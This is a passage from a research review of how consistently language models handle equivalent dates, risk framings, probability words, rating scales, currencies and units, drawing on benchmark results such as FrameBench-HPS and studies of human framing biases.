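| Convert a year | 1992 is Heisei 4 | Nearly perfect for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the Japanese models; mixed for the English ones |
| Add ten years across a change of era | Ten years after 19 September, Heisei 27, is 19 September, Reiwa 7 | The best Japanese model scored 99% for the change from Heisei to Reiwa, but all nine small models did badly on the two earliest changes |
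| Recall a birth year | The skater Mao Asada was born in Heisei 2 | Every model did better with Gregorian years |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 converted years almost perfectly but struggled to add ten years across a change of Japanese era. The sum is easy in three steps. Heisei 27 is 2015, ten years later is 2025, and 2025 is Reiwa 7. But the examples in the prompts showed only the final answer, which encouraged the models to skip the steps. A common mistake was to give a year such as "Heisei 37", as if the Heisei era had never ended. Reddy and colleagues found a similar problem when models had to read unfamiliar digits and calculate at the same time.

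The recall task also tested whether models that gave a fact correctly in one calendar gave it correctly in the other. When Japanese models gave the correct era year for someone's birth, some also gave the correct Gregorian year more than 80% of the time, while others did so only about half the time.

Many of these errors probably occur because the models rarely saw some dates in training. For the one model with public training data, accuracy at adding ten years was closely related to how often years of the later era appeared in that data (a correlation of 0.996, though from only four changes of era). *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that scores on tests of temporal reasoning more generally depended mainly on knowledge, and less on skill with numbers or logic.

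### One calendar, many formats

Changing the format of a Gregorian date affects accuracy too. In *Date Fragments*, Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) tested ten models, most of them small, on questions rewritten in several date formats. GPT-4o-mini, the best of them, had an accuracy of 71.2% with dates written like 14/03/2025 and 61.2% with dates written like 14032025. The models scored 88–97% on recognising that two formats meant the same date, but only 24–65% on date arithmetic.

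Some questions were ambiguous. One asked for the date 10,000 days before 5/4/2025, which is 18 November 1997 if the starting date is 5 April and 17 December 1997 if it is 4 May. The answer key accepted both. This is fair to the models, but the test can't detect a model that reads the same date in different ways on different occasions.

Tokenization may explain part of the effect of format. The tokenizers of GPT-4o and Llama 3 split 10271606 (27 October 1606) into 102, 716 and 06, so no token matches the month, day or year. Across formats and models, accuracy was lower when the tokenizer fragmented dates more severely, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.42). The paper's explanation of why separators help is also inconsistent, because it associates them with both more pieces and less fragmentation.

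Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) came closest to a paired test of calendars in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They translated 750 English questions into four other languages and wrote each question in four date formats. One of the formats used the Hijri calendar in Arabic and Hausa, a West African language, and the traditional lunar calendar in Chinese. The paper reports accuracy by language but not by calendar. GPT-4o scored 71% in Arabic, 54% in English and 52% in Hausa, but the Arabic and Hausa averages combine Hijri and Gregorian dates.

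The study suggests that splitting dates into pieces matters more in some languages than in others. Models that split dates more badly did much worse at date arithmetic in Hausa and Arabic (correlations of −0.97 and −0.89), but it made little difference in English (−0.17). The models may have seen enough English dates in training to put the pieces back together.

Working out times can be difficult even within a single calendar. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduces CivilTime-Bench, a test of the irregularities in everyday timekeeping. When clocks go forward in spring, for instance, the minute after 1:59 is 3:00. Other questions involve the international date line, time zones such as Nepal's, which is 5 hours 45 minutes ahead of universal time, and the standard numbering of weeks, which puts 1 January 2021 in week 53 of 2020.

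On 500 realistic questions, GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, scored 73.2% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 57.8%. Four small open models scored between 10% and 28%. The researchers capped answers at 128 tokens, which left little room to work through a question. Training on 60,000 similar questions raised one of the open models, Mistral 7B, to 81.4% on computer-generated questions but 45.2% on the realistic ones. The model seems to have learned the question templates better than the rules of timekeeping, although missing answers partly explain the low scores.

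### Failed conversion or changed judgment?

All these tests have a right answer, so they measure conversion, calculation and recall, not whether a model would judge the same situation differently when its dates are in another calendar. A model might approve the shopkeeper's loan when the deadline is written as 31 March 2027 but refuse it when the deadline is written as 23 Shawwal 1448. As with the loan in rupees, the model may have got the conversion wrong, or it may have found the right day and still judged the loan more harshly.

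A tester could distinguish a conversion error from a changed judgment by adding a third version that gives the Hijri date and the number of days until the deadline. If the model approves the loan in this version, as it did in the Gregorian one, the problem was the conversion, but if it still refuses, the calendar has changed the judgment itself. As with currencies, every version should state where the borrower lives and earns money.

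Nobody seems to have tested whether a model's answers change between any two calendars, though suitable questions exist. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) measures how a model weighs time against money by making it choose between two rewards that differ in size and delay. Repeating those choices with the dates of both rewards written in each calendar would show whether a model is less patient in one of them.

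The tester would first have to check how orderly the choices are within a single calendar. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later did not vary with delay and reward size as standard theories of discounting require. A model whose choices are already erratic with Gregorian dates would often choose differently across calendars for reasons unrelated to the calendar.

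Even an irrelevant date can change models' answers. The software around many models inserts the current date into hidden instructions before the user's prompt. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only this date, on tasks whose answers didn't depend on it, and tested six open models with up to 24 billion weights under greedy decoding. Switching between two dates within 2024–2026 typically changed 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, while overall accuracy moved by only 2.3 points. A change of a single day affected 4.3% of answers. A comparison of calendars therefore has to use the same hidden date for every version.

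## Do risk assessments change when the same risk is written differently?

Models often change their advice when a prompt gives the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. In a test of 240 decisions, seven models changed their recommendation about a third of the time, though they rarely went all the way from yes to no. Unlike most tests of units and calendars, this one measures judgment. But switching from success to failure also changes what the prompt emphasizes, so the test is weaker evidence about changes in format alone, such as "5%" to "1 in 20". No published study appears to have asked models to rate the same risk in those two forms.

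### How people read risks

Experiments on people suggest what to look for in models. Suppose 5% of borrowers like the shopkeeper fail to repay. People generally see a risk as greater when it is written as "1 in 20" than as "5%", and greater still as "10 in 200" (Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, 2023, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*). In the second effect, which psychologists call ratio bias, people pay too much attention to the first number and too little to the second.

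Writing a risk differently can reverse which of two risks people rate as higher. Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, describe a 1997 experiment by Yamagishi in which people rated cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when told it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second risk is nearly twice the first. They also cite a study of medical treatments in which people accepted a risk of death of up to 37.1% when the researchers gave deaths per 100 patients, but only up to 17.6% when they gave deaths per 1,000.

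Risks written as "1 in *X*" cause a different mistake. Some readers think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. In research cited in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), almost 30% of German and American participants could not say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 was the largest risk.

The evidence on periods of time is mixed. Chandran and Menon (2004), in *When a Day Means More than a Year*, gave 46 students an article about glandular fever that described its dangers as occurring either "every day" or "every year". The students then estimated their own chance of catching it on a scale from 0 to 100. The average estimate was 22.0 for those who read "every day" and 4.9 for those who read "every year". The researchers argue that "every day" makes a danger feel closer and more concrete.

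However, the two articles were not equivalent. Both said only that a "significant number" of people were affected, without giving a figure. A significant number every day adds up to far more people than a significant number every year, so the group that read the daily version may have had good reason to worry more.

Bonner and Newell included the figures and found the opposite. They asked 48 students to rate eleven causes of death in Australia from 0 to 25, once with daily deaths and once, a week apart, with yearly deaths. Cancer, for example, killed 100 people a day or 36,500 a year. On average, the students rated all eleven causes higher with yearly figures (14.5 against 13.2 overall), even though rounding had made most of those figures slightly too low. But 18 of the 48 students gave higher average ratings with the daily figures.

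Models learn from text that people wrote, so they could have picked up any of these habits. They could also avoid them all by converting every risk to the same form before judging it. The human results are therefore a source of hypotheses to test on models, including two conflicting ones about time periods.

### Converting a risk between periods

Before blaming a model for rating a daily risk and a yearly risk differently, a tester has to make sure that the two really match. Counts of events are easy, since 100 deaths a day is 36,500 a year. A probability needs more care. If an event has the same chance *p* of happening in every period, regardless of what happened before, the chance of getting through *t* periods without it is (1 − *p*)ᵗ. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

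1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ.

A Hijri year is about 0.97 of a Gregorian year, so *t* is 0.97 when converting a Gregorian yearly risk to a Hijri one.

| Period | If the yearly risk is 1% | If the yearly risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.00275% | 0.061% |
| One Hijri year | 0.97% | 19.5% |
| Ten years | 9.6% | 89.3% |

Multiplying a small risk by the number of periods gives nearly the correct total risk. For larger risks this method is very inaccurate, and would turn a yearly risk of 20% into a ten-year risk of 200%.

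"A 1% risk per Gregorian year" and "a 0.97% risk per Hijri year" describe the same danger, so a model should give the same verdict on whether the activity is too risky. If a tester changes the calendar but leaves the figure at 1%, the risk rises to about 1.03% per Gregorian year. A higher rating would then be correct in principle, but the difference is too small to justify a new recommendation except in the closest cases. Changing "year" to "day" without adjusting the figure would be a serious error, because a risk of 1% a day comes to about 97% over a year.

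The formula also assumes that the risk is constant over time, so the equivalence doesn't hold in every case. The shopkeeper owes the whole sum on a single day, so a 5% chance of missing that payment is not spread evenly over the months before it. Restating it as a monthly risk would describe a different loan. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the period in their test of 240 decisions, so their results can't show whether models share either of the human biases about days and years.

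### Chances of success and chances of failure

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 draft 288 situations in which someone has to make an important decision, then selected and edited 240 of them for their test, FrameBench-HPS. In one, a person with $20,000 in savings is thinking of investing $8,000 in a friend's startup. One version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and another gives a 40% chance that the investment will not lead to one.

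Each situation appeared in three wordings, each with four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), for a total of 2,880 prompts. The third wording was meant to be neutral but still mentioned the positive outcome, so the main comparison is between the other two. Two annotators checked that the versions of each situation described the same decision. The seven models, all from 2024 to 2026, answered at temperature 0.

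| Model | Recommendation changed | Yes and no reversed | Average rise in risk rating when the prompt gave the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |
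| All seven | 32.4% | 0.63% | 0.285 |

The recommendation changed in 2,153 of the 6,644 comparisons (32%). GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, raises the average, but the other six still average about 27%. Only 42 comparisons switched between yes and no, and the rest of the changes were into or out of "uncertain". When the wording changed from the chance of success to the chance of failure, the answer went from uncertain to no in 1,301 cases and from yes to uncertain in 681. These make up 92% of the changes, so when the advice changed, it was almost always more cautious with the failure wording.

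Counting only reversals would have missed most of these changes. The missed changes can matter because a lender may ask for more information after an answer of "uncertain" but refuse the loan after a "no".

The failure version raised risk ratings by an average of 0.285 on the scale from 1 to 5. The rise was 0.54 when the chance of success was 20%, and shrank steadily to 0.11 when it was 80%. One possible explanation is that mentioning failure raises the rating whatever the number, while a large number raises it further and a small one lowers it. These effects would add up when success has a 20% chance, because the failure version then contains the figure 80%, and would partly cancel when success has an 80% chance and the figure is 20%. The experiment wasn't designed to separate them.

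The difference also appeared in ratings by three annotators, who scored 140 pairs of answers from 1 to 5 on how risky they made the action seem, without knowing which version each answer came from. Answers scored 3.51 when the prompt had mentioned failure, against 3.24 for the other version.

To compare these changes with repeat noise, the researchers rewrote 32 of the situations in a more conversational style and ran each version three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two runs of the same version gave different recommendations 7.1% of the time, while a run of the original and a run of the rewrite differed 34.3% of the time, so repeat noise can't explain most of the effect. The effect ranged from 14% for Gemini to 57% for GPT-4o-mini.

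### Emphasis as well as format

Unlike a change from metres to centimetres, a change from 60% success to 40% failure alters which outcome the prompt names, and so what a reader thinks about first. It may also be a sign that the writer is worried about failure. Most of the situations don't state how much the person could bear to lose, so some extra caution might be a reasonable response to that worry, which is consistent with Sher and McKenzie's argument about information leakage.

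This probably does not justify a change in nearly a third of cases, since the prompt states the exact chance. A tester could check by describing the person's finances and attitude to risk in every version. Still, the 32.4% does not estimate how often advice would change if "5%" were rewritten as "1 in 20", which leaves the named outcome the same.

Poor arithmetic is an unlikely cause. Turning a 40% chance of failure into a 60% chance of success takes one subtraction, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which normally reason before they answer, still changed about a third of their recommendations. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, describes a case where models did fail to calculate. Jhang gave four models the success rates of two groups, or the matching failure rates, and asked for the overall chance of success. For example, if 60%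 of people are in a group with a 50% success rate and the rest are in one with a 40% rate, the answer is 46% in either version. The models' answers to the two versions differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points when they answered immediately, but the difference disappeared when they wrote out the arithmetic.

### Two remedies

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of making the advice more consistent, using the same 32 situations and three models. First, they instructed the models to work out both probabilities and ignore whether the prompt was phrased positively or negatively. Second, they used a simple form of canonicalization, replacing the sentence about probability with one that gave both the chance of success and the chance of failure.

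| Prompt | Recommendation changed | Average rise in risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational version | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| With the instruction | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| With both probabilities | 6.7% | −0.01 |

The instruction removed only about a third of the changes. Stating both probabilities reduced them to the level seen when the same prompt is repeated, because it made the success and failure versions identical. Software can therefore remove the difference before the prompt reaches the model, but this result does not show that the model has become better at recognising equivalent risks.

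The new sentence also gave the chance of success first. If the order matters, every user would get advice biased in the same direction, and a consistency test would not detect it. Stating both figures still seems a sensible precaution, and Schneider and colleagues recommend it for people too.

### Percentages and frequencies

Jhang's study also comes closest to comparing percentages with frequencies in models, but it tests calculation. Models had to calculate the probability that someone who tests positive has a condition. In one problem, 1% of people have the condition, the test detects 90% of them, and it wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. The same problem in frequencies has 10,000 people, of whom 100 have the condition. The test is positive for 90 of those 100 and for 990 of the other 9,900. So 90 of the 1,080 people who test positive, or 8.3%, have the condition.

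People tend to do better with the frequencies, which also save them some steps. The models had little room to improve, because all six configurations that Jhang tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, came close to the right answers with either format when they gave a single direct estimate.

Current models are therefore unlikely to misread "1 in 20" in the way some people do. But a model that knows the two figures are equal could still describe "1 in 20" as more worrying, just as the models in FrameBench-HPS gave different advice about probabilities that they could easily convert. A direct test would ask a model to rate the same loan with the chance of default written as 5%, 1 in 20 and 50 in 1,000, naming the same outcome each time.

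### Words for probabilities

People often describe risks in words, such as "unlikely". These words don't convert to fixed numbers, so "an unlikely default" and "a 20% chance of default" can mean the same thing only in some contexts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, defines "unlikely" as anything from 0% to 33%. A reader without that definition may interpret the word differently.

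Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, 2026) asked 19 models what probability, from 0 to 100, each of eleven expressions stood for, and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them somewhat higher numbers. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. People also disagree most about this expression, with some placing it near zero and others near fifty.

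The researchers then tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave the model a number and asked for a word to describe it, then asked in a separate conversation what number the word stood for. A model that always answered 50 would be wrong by 25 points on average.

| Model | Average difference between the first number and the last |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 points |
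| GPT-4o-mini | 12.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 points |

A few points of error are unavoidable because one word covers a range of numbers. Errors of more than 25 points, which four of the 19 models made, lose almost all information about the original risk. This loss matters when one AI system writes a summary that another uses to make a decision. If the first describes a 10% chance of default as "unlikely", the second has to estimate the figure from that word.

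Choosing a suitable word to describe a probability is a separate skill. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models 100 probability estimates for events such as floods or allergic reactions. For each one, the models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the estimate was.

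The researchers scored how well the order of the phrases followed the order of the probabilities, and penalized models that left some phrases unused. On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 and always chose the same phrase for the same input. Its choices differed from published expert definitions by an average of 8 percentage points. The other models, most of them small, had average errors of 24 to 41 points. Stating the most likely value in the prompt did not help, which suggests that the models had trouble choosing the words rather than reading the numbers.

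Every model did much worse at describing uncertainty. None scored above 0.40 on the main measure. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, or 0.57 under a different definition of uncertainty. The models mostly used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the data showed.

Most models also used different phrases for the same probability depending on the subject, such as a flood or a restaurant. The direction of the change varied by model. GPT-5.4 was largely unaffected.

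The two studies differ on how these errors would mislead a reader. Petridis and colleagues argue that because models attach higher numbers to words than people do, a person who reads "unlikely" will infer a lower risk than the model estimated. But Cerda-Mardini and colleagues looked at the words models actually chose and found that models tended to overstate how likely events were. How a model interprets a word is evidently not a reliable guide to how it uses the word. Giving the number alongside the word avoids the problem, and Schneider and colleagues cite evidence that people understand climate risks better when the two always appear together.

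### The scale of the answer

A question can also change the scale on which it asks for an answer. If a model rates the shopkeeper's loan 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, it should rate it 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, because both are a quarter of the way up. In general, a rating *r* on a scale from *a* to *b* becomes

*z* = (*r* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*),

and equivariance requires *z* to stay the same. This is a less secure conversion than metres to centimetres, since it assumes that the steps on each scale are equal and nobody has defined what a 2 means.

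In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) tested this on 11,700 short texts with five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models rated the political leaning of news sentences, the sentiment of film reviews and how abusive online comments were. The 16 rating scales varied in length and in whether they included decimals or negative numbers.

Changing one of these features moved *z* by about 0.10 on average and moved about 20% of texts into a different third of the scale. Some of this movement is unavoidable, because a text that should get a *z* of 0.3 has to get 0 or 0.5 on a scale with only three whole numbers. Variation between repeated runs may account for some more. Giving the models a detailed list of criteria did not make them more consistent, but more reasoning helped some of them.

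Toxicity ratings changed the most, especially when a scale with negative numbers replaced one without. Negative numbers fit sentiment, which runs between two opposites, better than toxicity, which runs from none to a lot and has no obvious opposite. Risk also runs from none to a lot, so risk ratings might be similarly sensitive, but Jo and colleagues did not test them. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) likewise found that models' ratings of sentiment and toxicity differed from human ratings more often on a scale from −3 to 3 than on scales from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100.

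The best scale seems to depend on the task. When models graded open-ended answers in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), they agreed with people most on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10. For calculated probabilities, Jhang found that asking four models to answer on an unusual scale, 0 to 13 or 0 to 15, instead of 0 to 100 increased their average error by between 6.8 and 11.5 percentage points. The increase is partly due to conversion, since a model that has worked out 46% must then turn it into 5.98 out of 13.

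None of these studies asked for ratings of risk, and Zhang and colleagues used only the 1-to-5 scale, without describing what each number meant. They found a rise of 0.285, or about 7% of the scale's length. That is a net change, after rises and falls have partly cancelled, so it can't be compared directly with the 10% in Jo and colleagues' study, which counts movement in either direction.

A lender who refuses any loan rated above 3 out of 5 therefore can't assume that a cut-off of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 would refuse the same loans. The prompt should also say which end of the scale is which. Petridis and colleagues added this to their instructions because some models had read the scale backwards in early trials. Even with that instruction, GPT-5.4 nano once gave "impossible" a probability of 90% when asked to explain its answers.

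## Do valuations and moral judgments change with the currency or unit of the stakes?

The few direct tests suggest that models value things similarly when prices appear in a different currency. In one test, three large models chose between hotel rooms priced in Hong Kong dollars or US dollars. They placed broadly similar values on features such as free cancellation in both currencies. Changing the language of a prompt has had far larger effects, and asking a model to price two gambles instead of choosing between them often reverses which one it ranks higher. Tests of moral judgments that change only the unit are hard to find.

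### How people misjudge money and units

People make several mistakes with money and units that models could have learned from human writing. In *Money Illusion*, Shafir, Diamond and Tversky (1997) describe a tendency to think in nominal values (the figures on a price tag or payslip) instead of real values (what the money will buy). Someone who gets a 5% raise while prices rise by 4% is barely better off, but the raise can still feel generous. In *Are individuals in China prone to money illusion?*, Mees and Franses found the illusion common there too, although Chinese respondents were often somewhat more likely than Americans to think in real values.

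People's valuations in an unfamiliar currency stay too close to the number they see. Raghubir and Srivastava (2002), in *Effect of Face Value on Product Valuation in Foreign Currencies*, found that people spend too little when a dollar is worth several units of the foreign currency, such as 4 Malaysian ringgits, and too much when it is worth a fraction of one, such as 0.4 Bahraini dinars. This face-value effect can reverse when people also know their budget in the foreign currency. Wertenbroch, Soman and Chattopadhyay (2007), in *On the Perceived Value of Money*, explain that people then look at how much money they would have left after paying, and that number looks large too. A tester who gives both the shopkeeper's loan and income in rupees could therefore see the opposite effect from one who converts only the loan.

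Differences also look bigger in smaller units. Briers, Pandelaere and Lembregts call this the unit effect in *How to make a 29% increase look bigger*. *Fooled by numbers* (Pandelaere, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between home cinema systems. The best system cost 50 euros more than the cheapest and scored half a point higher for quality on a scale from 0 to 10, and 16% of people chose it. When the same scores appeared on a scale from 0 to 1,000, making the difference 50 points, about 45% chose it.

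The unit effect disappeared in another of these experiments when an earlier task had reminded people that the same period could be given in days or in months. *The role of evaluation mode on the unit effect* (Schley, Lembregts and Peters, 2017) found a weaker effect when people saw the options one after another than when they saw them together. *Is bigger always better?* (Cadario, 2016) found signs that highly numerate people were more prone to the effect when comparing cars' carbon emissions, so skill at arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid it.

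### Money illusion in models

Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025), in *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, asked six models the 1997 survey questions, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered each question ten times. In one question, Ann gets a 2% raise in a year without inflation, while Barbara gets 5% in a year with 4% inflation, so Ann gains more in real terms. In another, Adam sells a house for 23% less than he paid, but prices in general have fallen by 25%, so he makes a small real gain. Two other sellers do better in nominal terms but make no real gain.

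| Question | Answer based on real values | Models | People in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is doing better economically? | Ann | 98% | 71% |
| Who is happier? | Ann | 47% | 36% |
| Who is more likely to leave for another job? | Barbara | 82% | 35% |
| Whose house sale went best? | Adam's | 98% | 37% |
| All prices and incomes rise 25%. Are you more or less likely to buy an armchair? | The same | 67% | 55% |

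The models nearly always based their answers to the two plainly economic questions on real rather than nominal values. The question about happiness is harder to interpret because it asks how someone would feel. If people do suffer from money illusion, Barbara may well be happier, and choosing her would be a good prediction.

The armchair question resembles Arrow's example of a consumer whose income and prices all double, except that here they rise by 25%. A third of the models' answers were "less likely", although the armchair costs the same share of income as before.

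The models' choices also changed with the description of a contract. They had to sell computers for delivery two years later, either at a fixed $1,200 or at whatever the price was by then. They chose the future price 72% of the time when the wording was neutral. This rose to 100% when the text explained that the future price would keep the seller's real profit about the same, and fell to 60% when it contrasted the future price with "selling at $1,200 for sure". The explanation gave the models extra help, so it changed more than the format.

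Some answers mentioned the 1997 study, so the models may have been recalling the expected answer. The questions are also about inflation, which changes what a dollar buys, while switching from dollars to rupees at a stated rate requires only one multiplication. A model could handle inflation well and currency conversion badly, or the reverse.

### Hotel rooms in two currencies

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested a change of currency directly. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose between two hotel rooms for a user in 240 dilemmas. The rooms could differ in view, floor, access to the hotel club, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ranged from 1,600 to 3,200 Hong Kong dollars a night.

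The models never stated what a view was worth. The researchers inferred it from the choices by assuming that each room has a utility, or overall attractiveness, of

*U* = *a* + Σ *b*ₖ*x*ₖ,

where *x*ₖ is a feature of the room, *b*ₖ is its weight and *a* allows for a preference for the first or second option. The probability of choosing room A is then

*P*(A) = exp(*U*ᴀ) / (exp(*U*ᴀ) + exp(*U*ʙ)).

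They found the weights *b* that best fitted each model's 240 choices. The price weight is negative, so the model's willingness to pay for feature *k* is −*b*ₖ/*b*(price), the price increase that cancels out the feature's appeal. For GPT-4o, club access added 7.44 to a room's utility and each extra Hong Kong dollar subtracted about 0.0055, so access was worth about 1,350 Hong Kong dollars a night.

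The table shows some of the values in Hong Kong dollars. The second figure in each pair comes from a repeat in which the researchers swapped the order of the two rooms. The last column comes from an earlier study of people.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511, 193 | 116, 365 | 264, 241 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874, 1,529 | 1,349, 1,473 | 849, 725 | 437 |
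| Free cancellation | 1,616, 1,234 | 712, 747 | 439, 403 | 122 |

The researchers then converted the prices to US dollars, at 0.13 to the Hong Kong dollar, and repeated the experiment. They concluded that the models were "rather robust against currency changes". But GPT-4o valued club access much more highly when prices were in US dollars, and in one run Llama preferred lower floors to higher ones.

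Some values became more extreme and others less so, which doesn't look like a face-value effect. A room that costs 1,600 Hong Kong dollars costs only 208 US dollars, so a model influenced by the smaller number should have been willing to pay more for every feature. These changes may be mostly noise, because just swapping the order of the rooms tripled GPT-4o's value for a view.

The test could have missed some effects of currency. Reusens and colleagues present the US results as a chart of averages and don't report how many of the 240 choices changed, so reversals in opposite directions may have cancelled out. The prompt also named no city, so the currency was a clue to the hotel's location. Both currencies are familiar, with a conversion factor of less than 8, so a change to rupees or Indonesian rupiah would be a harder test.

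The models were much more sensitive to descriptions. Removing the prompt's explanation that the club offered breakfast and evening cocktails cut Llama's valuation of the club from 1,874 to 864 Hong Kong dollars. Adding a sentence or two about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled what Gemini would pay for the harbour view and more than quadrupled what the other two models would pay.

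### Ratings and fractions in a shop

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, also used money to measure the effect of wording. A model chose between two equally good products, one of which carried an extra claim or a different description. The researchers raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. That increase is the wording's price-equivalent.

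Writing a rating as 9.6 out of 10 instead of 4.8 out of 5 was worth 0.0% of a product's price to GPT-4o, and so was the choice between "25%" and "1 in 4". But GPT-4o preferred a product with the line "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" to one with the line "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" until the first cost 22.3% more. As with the success and failure wordings that Zhang and colleagues tested, naming the good outcome mattered far more than changing the number's format.

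The two zeros are encouraging but not conclusive. GPT-4o received both formats side by side, which made them easy to compare, whereas a user normally sees only one. A model that always picks the first product would also score zero, because each product came first half the time, and Buecheler and colleagues warn that this bias can look like indifference. The test also differs from the one in which people showed the unit effect, which would require both products to have ratings out of 10 in one version and out of 1,000 in the other.

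### The price of waiting

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked six models to accept or reject offers on a user's behalf, such as a refund for waiting an extra hour for an appointment. The price of waiting is the refund a model accepts half the time. In English, this price ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The researchers also tried ten variations of the prompt, including three translations. All of them kept the money in euros and the wait in minutes, so the study doesn't directly test the effect of changing currencies or units. It does show how much the language of the prompt can matter.

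| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

Cedro and colleagues describe the increases as up to a hundredfold, but Llama's price rose more than a thousandfold in Chinese. The highest offer was €1,000, so "over €1,000" may mean that the model would have refused any sum. The increases don't follow differences in the cost of living between countries.

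Another result suggests that the digits in a sum can affect how models value it. Some models accepted most offers above a certain sum but tended to reject exactly €10, €100 or €1,000. Converting €10 to another currency would usually produce a less round number, which might change the decision. The prompts gave every sum in euros and cents, so €10 would have read "10 euros and 0 cents", and this wording may partly explain the rejections. Asking the models to reason first greatly reduced this tendency.

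### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

A valuation can also change when a question asks for a different form of answer. An 80% chance of winning 5 dollars and a 20% chance of winning 20 dollars are both worth 4 dollars on average. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that many people choose the safer gamble in a pair like this but demand a higher price to sell the riskier one.

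Models also rank gambles differently when they choose between them than when they price them. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 gave choices and selling prices for 28 pairs of gambles, each in a separate conversation. At the lowest reasoning settings, the choice and the prices ranked the gambles differently 48.4% of the time. At the highest settings, this fell to 30.7%. In most of those cases (25.4 of the 30.7 percentage points), the model chose the safer gamble but set a higher price for the riskier one.

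Some of this disagreement is ordinary variation between runs. But if a model chooses the safer gamble with probability *p* and prices it higher with probability *q*, its choices and prices must disagree in at least |*p* − *q*| of pairs, however they are paired. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.35, that minimum is 45%. The average minimum in the experiment was still 27.1% at the highest reasoning settings, so random variation can't explain most of the result. Inconsistency was rare when one gamble was better in every respect.

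One explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the prize, because both are amounts of money, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports a related split, in which ten models treated monetary gains and losses differently when rating one at a time how each would feel, but largely not when choosing. A tester therefore can't assume that a model that makes the same choices in dollars and rupees will also set equivalent prices in both.

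### Moral judgments

Moral judgments are worth testing for unit effects because professional judges show such effects. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, found that trial judges gave shorter sentences for the same hypothetical crimes when they had to sentence in months instead of years.

Existing moral tests of models mostly change the stakes themselves. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models decided whether to sacrifice some people to save others. Llama 3.2 90B chose to act about 10% of the time when one person would be saved for every ten sacrificed, and 60% of the time when ten would be saved for every one sacrificed. This measures scope sensitivity, which is whether a judgment responds to the size of the stakes. People often lack it, and *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026)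 reviews evidence that compassion fades even when the number of people in need rises from one to two.

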